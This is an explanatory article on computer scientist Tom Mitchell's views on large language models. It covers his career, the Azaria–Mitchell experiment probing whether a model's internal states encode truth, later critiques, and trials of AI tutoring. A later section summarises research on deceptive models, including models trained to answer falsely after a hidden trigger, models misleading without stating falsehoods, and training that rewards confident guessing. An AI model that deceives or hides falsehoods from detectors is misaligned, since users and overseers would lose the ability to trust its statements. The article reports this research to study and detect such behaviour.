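# Tom Mitchell's public views on large language models, their risks and their effects on society

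## Who Tom Mitchell is and where he has spoken about language models

Tom Michael Mitchell (born 1951) is an American computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. He works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs improve through experience instead of following hand-written rules. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also commented publicly on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and then usually trained further to answer and act as users want.

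Tom Mitchell has made a modest number of comments, spread across talks, essays, news stories, a podcast and co-written reports. They are easy to confuse with those of Melanie Mitchell and Margaret Mitchell, AI researchers who discuss the same systems. Melanie Mitchell also works at the Santa Fe Institute, where Tom Mitchell sits on the science board, according to the institute's *Tom Mitchell*.

### Career and research

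Mitchell studied electrical engineering at MIT and took his doctorate at Stanford in 1979. His thesis system, Version Spaces, learned general descriptions from examples. It kept track of every hypothesis that fitted the examples so far, rather than revising a single one. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026), a lecture at CMU, he calls it the first symbolic learning algorithm that provably converged on an answer and could also detect when it had converged. It could also choose which example to have labeled next, picking the one whose label would rule out the most hypotheses.

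In 1980 Mitchell, an assistant professor at Rutgers University, organised the first workshop on machine learning with Jaime Carbonell and Ryszard Michalski. One participant, Tom Dietterich, remembers about thirty people and "thirty completely different talks". Mitchell came to CMU as a visitor in 1986 and taught a course there with Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Mitchell says that course was a large part of why he stayed.

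Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, published in 1997, defines a program as learning if experience improves its performance at a task, according to some measure. *In the cradle of AI* (Trotter, Clacks and Moreland, 2024) recounts how he founded CMU's Machine Learning Department, the first in the world, in 2006 and ran it for ten years. He was interim dean of the School of Computer Science in 2018 and 2019.

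Two lines of his research bear on what he says about LLMs, and one of them concerns language in the brain. Mitchell and his collaborators scan people with functional MRI, which gives a three-dimensional picture of brain activity about once a second, and train programs to read the pictures. When Smith (2026), in *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, asked about his background in the field, Mitchell named a program that works out which noun a person is thinking of as one of his favourite applications. Like an LLM, the brain is an opaque network, and Mitchell had spent years looking for meaning in its activity before LLMs appeared.

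Mitchell's other research area is online teaching. In January 2023 his group put a trained model on CK12.org, a site with free school materials, where it chooses which hint to show a student who is stuck on a question. Mitchell writes on his Carnegie Mellon University home page that the site has used the model well over a million times. He has also worked with LLMs, on a tutoring program in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 plays a pupil for the human student to teach and a second copy plays a professor who occasionally steps in. This work gives him first-hand knowledge of AI in education and a stake in it.

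### How an LLM learns

In the textbook's terms, an LLM's task is to predict the next word, its experience is a huge collection of writing, and its performance measure is the probability it gave to the actual next word. In his lecture, Mitchell passes on a point from the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun, that you can remove a word from a string of words and force the program to predict it. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the answers come from the data itself. Nobody needs to label the examples, so the whole web can be used as training material.

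A single step of training goes roughly like this. The network takes in a stretch of text and converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Its layers combine these lists, and the last layer gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each connection in the network contributed to the penalty, and the program shifts every connection slightly to lower it. Then it moves on to more text.

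In a clip that Mitchell plays in the lecture, Hinton describes a small version of this that he built in the 1980s. He turned the facts in some family trees into triples of a person, a relation and another person, and trained a network to predict the last term from the first two. He used 104 of the 112 triples for training and the other eight for testing. Hinton estimates that current models learn from roughly a trillion examples, but he calls it the same idea.

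Much of what changed in between is scale and design. In their chapter *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft trace current systems to the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism learns which parts of the input matter for each part of the output, however far apart they are. The trained model writes one word at a time, adding each predicted word to its input before predicting the next.

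A network with only this training continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it again on instructions and good responses written by people, which is called instruction tuning. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and an automatic scorer trained on those ratings guides further training on many more cases than people could judge by hand. ChatGPT's conversational manner comes largely from these later stages.

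### Why people asked him

The recipe does not explain why ChatGPT surprised even specialists. Horvitz and Mitchell describe "scaling laws," under which errors in next-word prediction fall predictably as developers add connections, data and computing power. But these laws were of little use for predicting which tasks a bigger model would suddenly be able to do, and in their February 2024 survey, they judged that scientists understood those jumps poorly. The public therefore had a product that could write essays and computer programs without an agreed account of the limits of its abilities.

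Teachers, reporters and politicians wanted an expert on AI. *The enigma of AI* (Trotter, Clacks and Moreland, 2024) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that government intervention would be critical, and the heads of four AI companies met Vice President Kamala Harris. Pittsburgh's television station went to the local university for CBS News' *CMU dean says AI needs 'guardrails'*. Mitchell was an obvious person to ask because he had written a textbook and founded a department. He and Horvitz point out that the leading models cost over $100 million to train, that universities lack the computing resources, and that the big advances had moved to industry. This limits his expertise, since he knows the methods very well but speaks about the largest models from outside the companies that build them.

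Mitchell was a guest on the podcast Technically Optimistic, together with Sal Khan of the online school Khan Academy. Emerson Collective's *Education and AI* announces the episode, and the transcript probably dates from July 2023. He chaired a task force on generative AI for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that advises the US government on technology, and talked with the investor Reid Hoffman at its summit in September 2023. Two months later he gave a video talk on schooling. The Acadia Institute for Data Analytics' *Where Can AI Take Education by 2030?* gives the host and abstract of a talk with the same title.

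The National Academy of Sciences and the Annenberg Trust commissioned Mitchell's chapter with Horvitz as background for a series of meetings. The same effort produced an editorial by Blau, Cerf and colleagues (2024), *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*. Mitchell was one of its 24 authors, who asked scientists to accept five principles of human accountability and proposed a standing council on AI in science, as Korsen (2024) reported in *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity*. Two months later Mitchell published his own essay, *How Can AI Accelerate Science, and How Can Our Government Help?* (2024). In October he spoke at a Pittsburgh meeting of federally funded AI institutes (Carnegie Mellon University, *AI Leadership Summit Explores How AI is Transforming Life*).

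Congress asked the National Academies to study AI and the workforce. Mitchell co-chaired the committee with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Report Investigates Workforce Implications of AI* covers the resulting study. Local reporters consulted him again on the subject for a PublicSource story about trade unions.

In 2026 he started a podcast, *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab produces. It opened with his own lecture and included thirteen weekly interviews with people who helped build the field. Among them were Hinton and LeCun on neural networks, Rich Sutton on reinforcement learning, Leslie Valiant on the theory of learning, and Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a car in the 1980s. The last guest was Bruce Buchanan, Mitchell's thesis adviser. Mitchell told Smith that people hear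 about machine learning in the news and are curious about it, and that he hoped to "demystify" it and show the human side of those who made it. He wanted everybody to be able to follow the series and professionals to find some surprises in it. Because the series is about the field's history, LLMs come up mostly at the end of that history.

| Date | Occasion | Form | Full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
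| Undated; newest item is from November 2024 | Home page, Carnegie Mellon University | His own writing | Yes |
| Probably July 2023 | Technically Optimistic, episode 4 | Podcast guest | Transcript |
| 21 September 2023 | SCSP summit, Washington, with Reid Hoffman | Moderated conversation | None known |
| November 2023 | "Where Can AI Take Education by 2030?" | Talk on video | Abstract from Acadia Institute for Data Analytics |
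| February 2024 | Chapter by Horvitz and Mitchell | Joint writing | Yes |
| 21 May 2024 | Editorial by Blau and colleagues | Group statement | Yes |
| July 2024 | Essay on AI and science by Mitchell | His own writing | Yes |
| 8 September 2024 | TribLive story by Trotter and colleagues | Quotation and paraphrase | Article only |
| 7–10 October 2024 | AI institutes' summit, Pittsburgh | Talk | None known |
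| November 2024 | National Academies report on AI and work | Consensus report; separate quotations from him in Carnegie Mellon University news | Yes |
| March 2025 | Technical.ly story, also in PublicSource | Paraphrase | Article only |
| May 2025 | Profiles Podcast | Interview | Audio and a short description |
| February 2026 | CMU lecture by Mitchell | Lecture, later a podcast episode | Transcript |
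| 26 February 2026 | Questions and answers with Smith | Written interview | Yes |
| 23 February–18 May 2026 | Podcast series by Mitchell | Host of 13 interviews | Transcripts |

The list is probably incomplete, particularly for the months after May 2026.

### How far each source gives his own view

The safest evidence is prose that Mitchell wrote alone, namely the home page and the July 2024 essay. The home page can be hard to date, however. It lists the November 2024 report, yet on it he also objects to "recent suggestions" of a ban on AI development and describes himself as currently chairing the SCSP task force. He seems to have added to the page gradually, so any given sentence may be much older than the newest entry.

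The 2026 lecture is nearly as good, because he speaks at length in his own voice. The transcript has errors that look like they came from speech-recognition software. For instance, Buchanan's chemistry program Meta-DENDRAL appears as "the metaphor program". Mitchell's argument is still clear, but a quotation that depends on a single word could be wrong. Ten other researchers also speak in the recording, and the fact that Mitchell played a clip of Hinton or LeCun does not mean he shares the view expressed in it.

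Direct quotations in news stories are Mitchell's own words, though someone else selected them. Paraphrases are weaker evidence of his views, and they can become firmer claims when repeated. A PublicSource reporter wrote that white-collar, college-educated professions "might be the most vulnerable" to AI, and attributed the idea jointly to Mitchell and a labour historian, Lou Martin. On its expert page, *Tom Mitchell*, Carnegie Mellon University presents the same sentence as something Mitchell "believes" and leaves out Martin. Similar caution applies to the biography in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, which says Mitchell "remains optimistic" about the future of AI, because he may have written that line or merely let it stand.

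The National Academies report states the consensus of a whole committee, so nobody can credit a particular sentence in it to Mitchell. As co-chairman he presumably accepted the text as a whole, but he might have put parts of it differently on his own. Carnegie Mellon University's news story about the report includes both his own views and the committee's. He speaks for himself when he says, "Change is coming, but it's really hard to predict exactly what and when." In his next sentence he switches to "we feel", and from there he speaks for the committee. The ten key findings in the story are also the committee's.

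The survey chapter has two authors and the editorial has 24, but the chapter is only slightly easier to use as evidence of Mitchell's own views. According to its figure captions, Mitchell drew the chart of model sizes, and he showed GPT-4 a photograph of four objects and asked it how to stack them. The captions don't show which of the two men wrote the surrounding paragraphs.

As a podcast host, he mostly asks questions, which are poor evidence of what he believes. Asking a guest about the dangers of AI shows little more than that he thought the answer worth hearing. But he sometimes gives his own opinion, and those remarks count as his views. In the lecture, for example, he plays Valiant's account of what was striking about the theory of learning, then tells the audience he would have given a different answer and says what it is.

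An episode description without a transcript is even weaker evidence of Mitchell's views. The description of his Profiles Podcast interview lists the balance between regulation and innovation among the subjects, in the interviewer's phrasing. This shows that the subject came up, but not where Mitchell would strike the balance. His silence on a subject does not reveal his view either. His lecture contains no forecast of catastrophe, but he had only an hour to cover seventy-five years of machine learning, and someone who feared catastrophe could have given the same lecture.

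## What he says language models can do, and whether they tell the truth

In his February 2026 lecture, Mitchell explains where "these amazing AI systems" came from. He says researchers spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered about a decade ago that training programs to become intelligent was much easier and worked much better. He is comparing the two methods, and doesn't define "intelligent" or go through what LLMs can and cannot do.

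Mitchell's own history of the field shows that the fifty years are a simplification. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned checkers by playing against itself, and after eight to ten hours it could beat him. Mitchell describes what followed as a series of waves. Researchers worked on one-layer neural networks through the 1960s, until Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not represent some very simple functions. Researchers then turned to programs that learned symbolic descriptions. Neural networks came back in the 1980s, when researchers showed how to train several layers, but methods based on probability later became more popular.

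Mitchell traces LLMs back to the 2000s, when more researchers came to suspect that their algorithms might already be good enough and that a shortage of data and computing power was limiting accuracy. In 2012 Hinton and his students entered a contest in naming the main object in a photograph. Their system, the only neural network in the contest, had an error rate of 15 or 16%, while the best older systems had stalled at about 25%. Researchers then tried deep networks on speech and text. The transformer was first an advance in machine translation, and together with self-supervised learning it led to the LLMs that companies released around 2022.

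This history gives Mitchell a reason to judge methods by their performance. He says "the cold, hard facts of what works best" come out in the long run, and he blames senior researchers for taking longest to accept each new approach. But he ends the lecture on the difference between knowing that a method works and knowing why it works.

### Hume's problem, applied to machines

The argument starts with a person who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. The examples fit that rule, but they fit equally well with a rule that allows for a black swan somewhere out of sight. To prefer the first rule, the person needs a further assumption, such as William of Ockham's policy of choosing the simplest hypothesis, or the belief that the future will be like the past. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove this belief either, because citing its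 past success already assumes that it is true. Generalising is therefore a useful habit that nobody has shown to be logically justified.

Learning programs also draw conclusions that go beyond their training data, and Mitchell told Smith that Hume's point about induction is "just as true when machines do it". Even for today's systems, we still have no proof, or anything like a rational justification, of why rules drawn from examples work so well on new cases. Mitchell wants to know which assumptions the programs make implicitly and when those assumptions hold. He bets that the answer would help researchers design better algorithms.

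The nearest thing to an answer in the lecture is Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, which makes the assumption explicit. Valiant supposed that the training examples and the later test examples come at random from the same source. If you grant him that, you can calculate how many examples a learner needs. In the simplest case, the learner has a finite number |H| of candidate rules and picks one that fits every example it has seen. The following number of examples is then enough:

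(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

Here ε is the highest error rate you will tolerate, and δ is the risk you accept of exceeding it. With a million candidate rules, a 5% error rate and a 1% risk, 369 examples are enough. But the guarantee no longer holds if new examples come from a different source, so someone who learned about swans in Europe has no guarantee about swans in Australia.

The argument applies to every learner, including people, so it does not imply that LLMs in particular are unreliable. It does limit what testing can establish. A developer can measure a model's error rate on thousands of questions, but expecting the same rate on a new kind of question requires an assumption that the test cannot supply. The argument also does not explain hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources.

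The best evidence of Mitchell's own view on hallucination is an experiment he published with Amos Azaria of Ariel University in Israel. He does not mention hallucination in the lecture or in the interview with Smith, though the National Academies committee he co-chaired warned that AI can make things up.

### An experiment with true and false sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) suspected that a model that predicts the next word well should have some information about whether the last sentence was true, because different text tends to follow true and false sentences. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well explain that people used to believe this, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. Azaria and Mitchell looked for this information in the model's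 internal state, meaning the numbers it computes in its layers as it processes text.

Azaria and Mitchell gave three reasons why models produce falsehoods even if the record exists. The first is that a model writes one word at a time and cannot take a word back. Suppose it has written "Pluto is the". The word "smallest" is a plausible next step, because people long called Pluto the smallest planet, but few true endings remain after it. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest dwarf planets. Azaria and Mitchell suggested "body ever classified as a planet" as a true ending, but that is also false, because astronomers counted the much smaller Ceres as a planet for decades in the nineteenth century.

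Their second reason is that a truth may have many possible wordings and a falsehood only a few. The true wordings then split the probability, and a single false one can be more probable than any of them. The third is that developers often have the model pick its next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and sometimes it picks a word that makes the sentence false.

To test the hunch, they put together 6,084 sentences on six topics. Each was meant to be clearly true or clearly false, and about half were true. For five topics, they wrote a true sentence from a row of a reliable table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results.

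Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence to an LLM and recorded the 4,096 numbers in one layer. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from those numbers alone whether the sentence was true. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning what true sentences about one topic, such as cities, have in common. They repeated this for every topic and for five layers in each of two models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of each model; guessing would score 50%.

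| Topic held out for the test | Sentences | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average of the six topics | | 71% | 83% |

The paper's abstract gives these averages as "71% to 83%". They somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, because they come from whichever layer did best on the test. At the last layer the averages were 64% and 71%. Still, the probe did far better than OPT's own answers. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT whether a sentence was true, its accuracy never exceeded 52%, and showing it a few labelled examples first raised the average only to about 54%.

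The probe also worked better than judging sentences by the probability the model assigns them. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first is a stock phrase. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the probe scored the first sentence at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

The probe did worse on sentences that OPT had generated, which is the case that matters for catching hallucinations. Three people checked 245 of these, and the probe's answers matched the majority judgment on 56% to 64% of them, depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, though fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold for "true", and accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%. When they asked GPT-4 whether the sentences were true, it got 84%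 right. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than OPT and a probe can only detect what is in the model it examines. But it suggests that even in 2023, asking a better model was a more practical check than probing a weak one.

OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B were small models, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. Researchers still disagree about what such a probe detects.

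### What the probe picked up

A probe could score 83% without detecting truth if it picked up some other property that correlated with truth in the test sentences. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, tested this possibility about two months after the first version of Azaria and Mitchell's paper appeared in April 2023. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got generally good results on the original topics. They then added negations to the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Of six probes trained on the original sentences, which contained few negations, five did worse than chance. Accuracy on the negated science facts was between 37% and 41%. When they trained new probes on the original science facts and negated sentences about companies, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%.

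A probe is also a learning program, and as in the black swan example, this one had learned a rule that fitted its examples but failed outside them. Levinstein and Herrmann list other rules that would also have fitted, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". More varied training sentences would eliminate some of these. But researchers can only train a probe on sentences they can label with confidence, and those tend to be sentences that textbooks assert and most people believe.

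Their other objection is that a probe might extract correct answers from numbers the model never uses to judge truth. If your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, you can forecast well by reversing them, but your forecasts are not his beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern counts as a belief only if the model uses it. They think whether LLMs have beliefs is an open empirical question, and they reject the argument that a system built to predict words could not have any.

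Later work has answered part of both objections. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, explained why negation causes trouble. True and false sentences separate along two directions in the internal state. Along one direction they separate the same way with or without a negation, and along the other the separation flips. Write t = +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p = +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that has learned only from plain sentences in effect computes

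a·t + b·t·p

with a and b both positive. For plain sentences this equals (a + b)·t, which has the right sign. For negated sentences it equals (a − b)·t, and if b is larger than a, the probe gets them systematically backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence lets a probe ignore the second term. In their summary of *Truth is Universal*, they report the same two directions in several models from Google and Meta, and an accuracy of 94% on simple statements.

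However, "universal" may be too strong. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the directions separating right from wrong answers differ from one task to another.

The objection about use also has a partial answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and trained a simple probe on their internal states. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.815, but the same probe fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. They then identified the few directions that change with the wording of the instruction and removed them from the probe, which brought the score back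 to 0.802. Pushing the internal state along the probe's direction also shifted the model's verdict, while pushes in random directions had essentially no effect, so the model does seem to use this signal.

But the signal was weaker before anyone asked the model for a judgment, scoring 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer and 0.812 after the question. So at least some of the model's assessment appears only when someone asks for it, which weakens the idea that a model already "knows" when it is writing something false.

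Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether the result is true. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text. That link helps a model complete true sentences about Obama's career, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace. The model's internal states are much alike in both cases.

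To test this, they gave two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model, 12,293 short factual prompts each. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the model had relied on an association with the subject. Probes on LLaMA's internal states distinguished correct answers from errors without such an association with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but from errors based on an association with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69. Association-based errors made up 1,406 of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, but they were concentrated on famous subjects, which people probably ask about most.

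Some of the 83% in the 2023 experiment probably came from recognising familiar associations. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, which is how hydrogen got the atomic number 34. Such pairings must be rare in training text, so a probe that recognised only familiar associations would have classified many of them correctly. But Cheang and colleagues studied only short completions by two fairly small models, and 0.69 is better than chance, so their results don't rule out a weak signal of truth itself.

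### Whether "lying" is the right word

A liar asserts something he believes to be false, usually to mislead. In the main experiment the models asserted nothing, because they were processing sentences that the researchers had supplied. In the smaller experiment OPT generated its own sentences, but it did so by adding the most probable next word each time, with no instruction or incentive to mislead anyone. Azaria and Mitchell often put "believes" and "know" in quotation marks in the body of the paper, though they use no quotation marks in the title.

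A probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers without the model being deceptive. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that in many cases the probe was just better calibrated on questions where the model was uncertain. On some sets of questions the model's answers were more accurate than the probe's, and combining the two could improve accuracy further.

Researchers who study deliberate deception now distinguish it more carefully from ordinary mistakes. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) count an answer as deceptive only if it misleads to serve some aim. They asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true, and low ratings identified deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had called for falsehoods. But some models trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger rated those answers as likely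 to be true. *Did You Lie?* (2026), an evaluation, found a similar weakness in probes. The probes worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply when the model had learned to lie in training.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Alignment researchers at Anthropic also caution that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting a falsehood.

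In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues blame everyday hallucination on the way developers score their models, an explanation that involves neither lying nor the trap of writing one word at a time. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores end up with a model that guesses confidently. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points.

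This is compatible with the premise of the 2023 experiment, since a model could carry a usable signal of its own uncertainty and still guess because training had rewarded guessing. A probe might catch some of the bad guesses, but the model would keep making them under the same scoring. Azaria and Mitchell made a related point in their limitations section, where they wrote that it may be more useful to detect whether a model is unsure than whether a statement is false. They suggested that the system delete statements the probe classed as false and mark doubtful ones so that users would treat them with caution.

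## What he expects AI to do to education and work

Mitchell expects LLMs to help transform online teaching this decade, even though pupils are badly placed to notice when a fluent answer is false. He has expressed this view with varying confidence. On his Carnegie Mellon University home page, he writes that AI "will truly revolutionize online education". According to the abstract of his November 2023 talk for the Acadia Institute for Data Analytics, if AI is ever going to revolutionise education, this should be the decade. A year later, in *AI and the Future of Work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell* (Smith, 2024), he said that AI "can" change education for the better, but that people would have to organise and fund the research.

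Mitchell's first reason is that online teaching sites have taught millions of students, so programs can learn from records that hold more teaching experience than a person could gather in a hundred years. His second is that LLMs can talk with students about what confuses them. He also told Smith that human tutoring is known to work. In the same interview, Brynjolfsson put the benefit of individual tutoring at up to two standard deviations. A gain that large would take a student from the middle of a class to above about 98% of it.

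### How the CK-12 system learns which hint helps

The system Mitchell's group built for the CK-12 site tests how much a program can learn from students' records. It uses no LLM. Experts wrote all the help, and the program learns only which piece to show. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for six science courses in middle and high school.

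A student who answers a practice question wrongly gets a second try, with one piece of help or none. Depending on the question, the help may be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer or the removal of a wrong option. To compare these options, the site first chose among them at random, from August 2022 to January 2023 in biology and then until May 2023 in the other five courses. About a million students took part, and the site made more than 23.8 million random choices. Because the site assigned help at random, a lasting difference in students' results must come from the help.

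Schmucker and colleagues treat the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. For each question, the program looks for the help with the highest average reward, where

reward = 0.4 × (second try) + 0.6 × (ability)

The second try counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Ability is estimated from the student's first answers to all the questions in the session, adjusted for the questions' difficulty. Help that also carries over to other questions therefore scores higher.

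On one biology question about proteins in the cell membrane, 31% of the students who got no help were right on the second try. A hint that "mono-" means single raised this to 69%, and a paragraph from the lesson raised it to 77%. But students who saw the hint did better over the whole session, with an ability score of 0.195 against 0.088, so the reward was 0.394 for the hint and 0.363 for the paragraph. That gap is well within the margin of error, and in such cases the program chooses the help with the best second-try rate, which here is the paragraph. Another hint, explaining the word "integral", didn't help, as only 26% of the students who saw it were right on the second try.

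In spring and summer 2023, the group compared the learned choices with random ones in over 166,000 live practice sessions. A session counts as complete when the student reaches ten right answers.

| Course | Sessions | Right on second try, random help | Right on second try, learned choice | Sessions completed, random help | Sessions completed, learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 62,464 | 58.5% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
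| Chemistry | 43,364 | 54.7% | 59.2% | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| Physical science | 20,243 | 55.2% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Earth science | 19,116 | 59.3% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Life science | 13,486 | 55.9% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Physics | 7,687 | 52.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

The program learned to choose better help than random selection, though that is a weak baseline. In the earlier biology data, a piece of help raised second-try success by an average of 6.1 percentage points over no help, but raised the share of completed sessions by only 0.6 points. The group measured outcomes only within a single practice session, so the results don't show whether students remembered more a month later.

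Even a million students provided too little data for some comparisons, because each question had to be tested separately. On average across the courses, the group could detect differences between kinds of help for 70.5% of questions when measuring success on the second try, but for only 11% when measuring ability over the session. They also tried to fit the help to the individual student, using measures such as ability and response time. Out of about 7,500 pieces of help, this significantly improved second tries for three and ability scores for one. On this site, giving everyone the best hint worked about as well as choosing one for each student. Most of the questions tested recall, and personalized help might matter more where students have to reason.

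### Tutors that hold a conversation

Mitchell's group also tested its LLM tutor and got a weaker result. *Ruffle&Riley* (Schmucker, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes the program, in which GPT-4 reads a lesson and writes review questions, along with the points a good answer should cover. The learner then explains the answers to a simulated pupil, Ruffle, and can ask a simulated professor, Riley, for help.

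The group ran two online studies with 100 adults each, using a 640-word lesson on the parts of a cell. In the second study, they kept the 72 people who passed their checks for attention and honesty. Those who only read the lesson gained 2.16 points on a six-point test, and those who used the tutor gained 1.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading took 5.5 minutes on average, and using the tutor took 20.8.

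The group checked the conversations and found the agents' statements correct, so hallucination was not the problem. But Ruffle often accepted incomplete explanations and moved on. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and adults in a single online session may not learn as schoolchildren do over a term. Enjoyment is poor evidence that a tutor teaches, because people in the first study rated the tutor as more enjoyable and more helpful than two simpler chatbots, yet their test scores were not significantly higher.

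Three larger randomised trials from 2026 better show what happens in real classes. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, picked at random, used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

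Teachers in both groups had the same training, so the Gemini lessons probably caused the gain. But the chatbot was only one part of those lessons, in which teachers set the goals and wrote starting prompts, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work afterwards. Google and Fab AI stress that the teachers' part was essential. Their trial supports the claim that an LLM can improve a lesson a teacher has built around it, while Mitchell's thesis is about AI agents that tutor students online. Students who started out stronger gained more. For a student one standard deviation below the average, the fitted trend implies a gain of only about 0.06.

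The Tennessee trial is closer to what Mitchell had in mind. In Carnegie Mellon University's news story about the National Academies report, he named Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, as an example of the new experiments in personal tutoring. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 middle schools for two years. Students picked at random practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as Khan Academy practice achieves without AI.

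Students made little use of the tutor. The median student sent it a message on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial therefore provides good evidence of what a school can expect from making Khanmigo available, but little evidence of how well it teaches a student who really talks to it. Neither of Mitchell's reasons explains why a struggling twelve-year-old would start a conversation with the tutor.

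Access to an AI tutor seems to have harmed students at a large US public university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The estimated loss in grades was larger for first-generation college students. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. With 30 instructors, differences in teaching and marking can make the estimate considerably less precise. The drop in website activity could also mean that students had moved their studying to the tutor, but then one would expect their grades to hold up.

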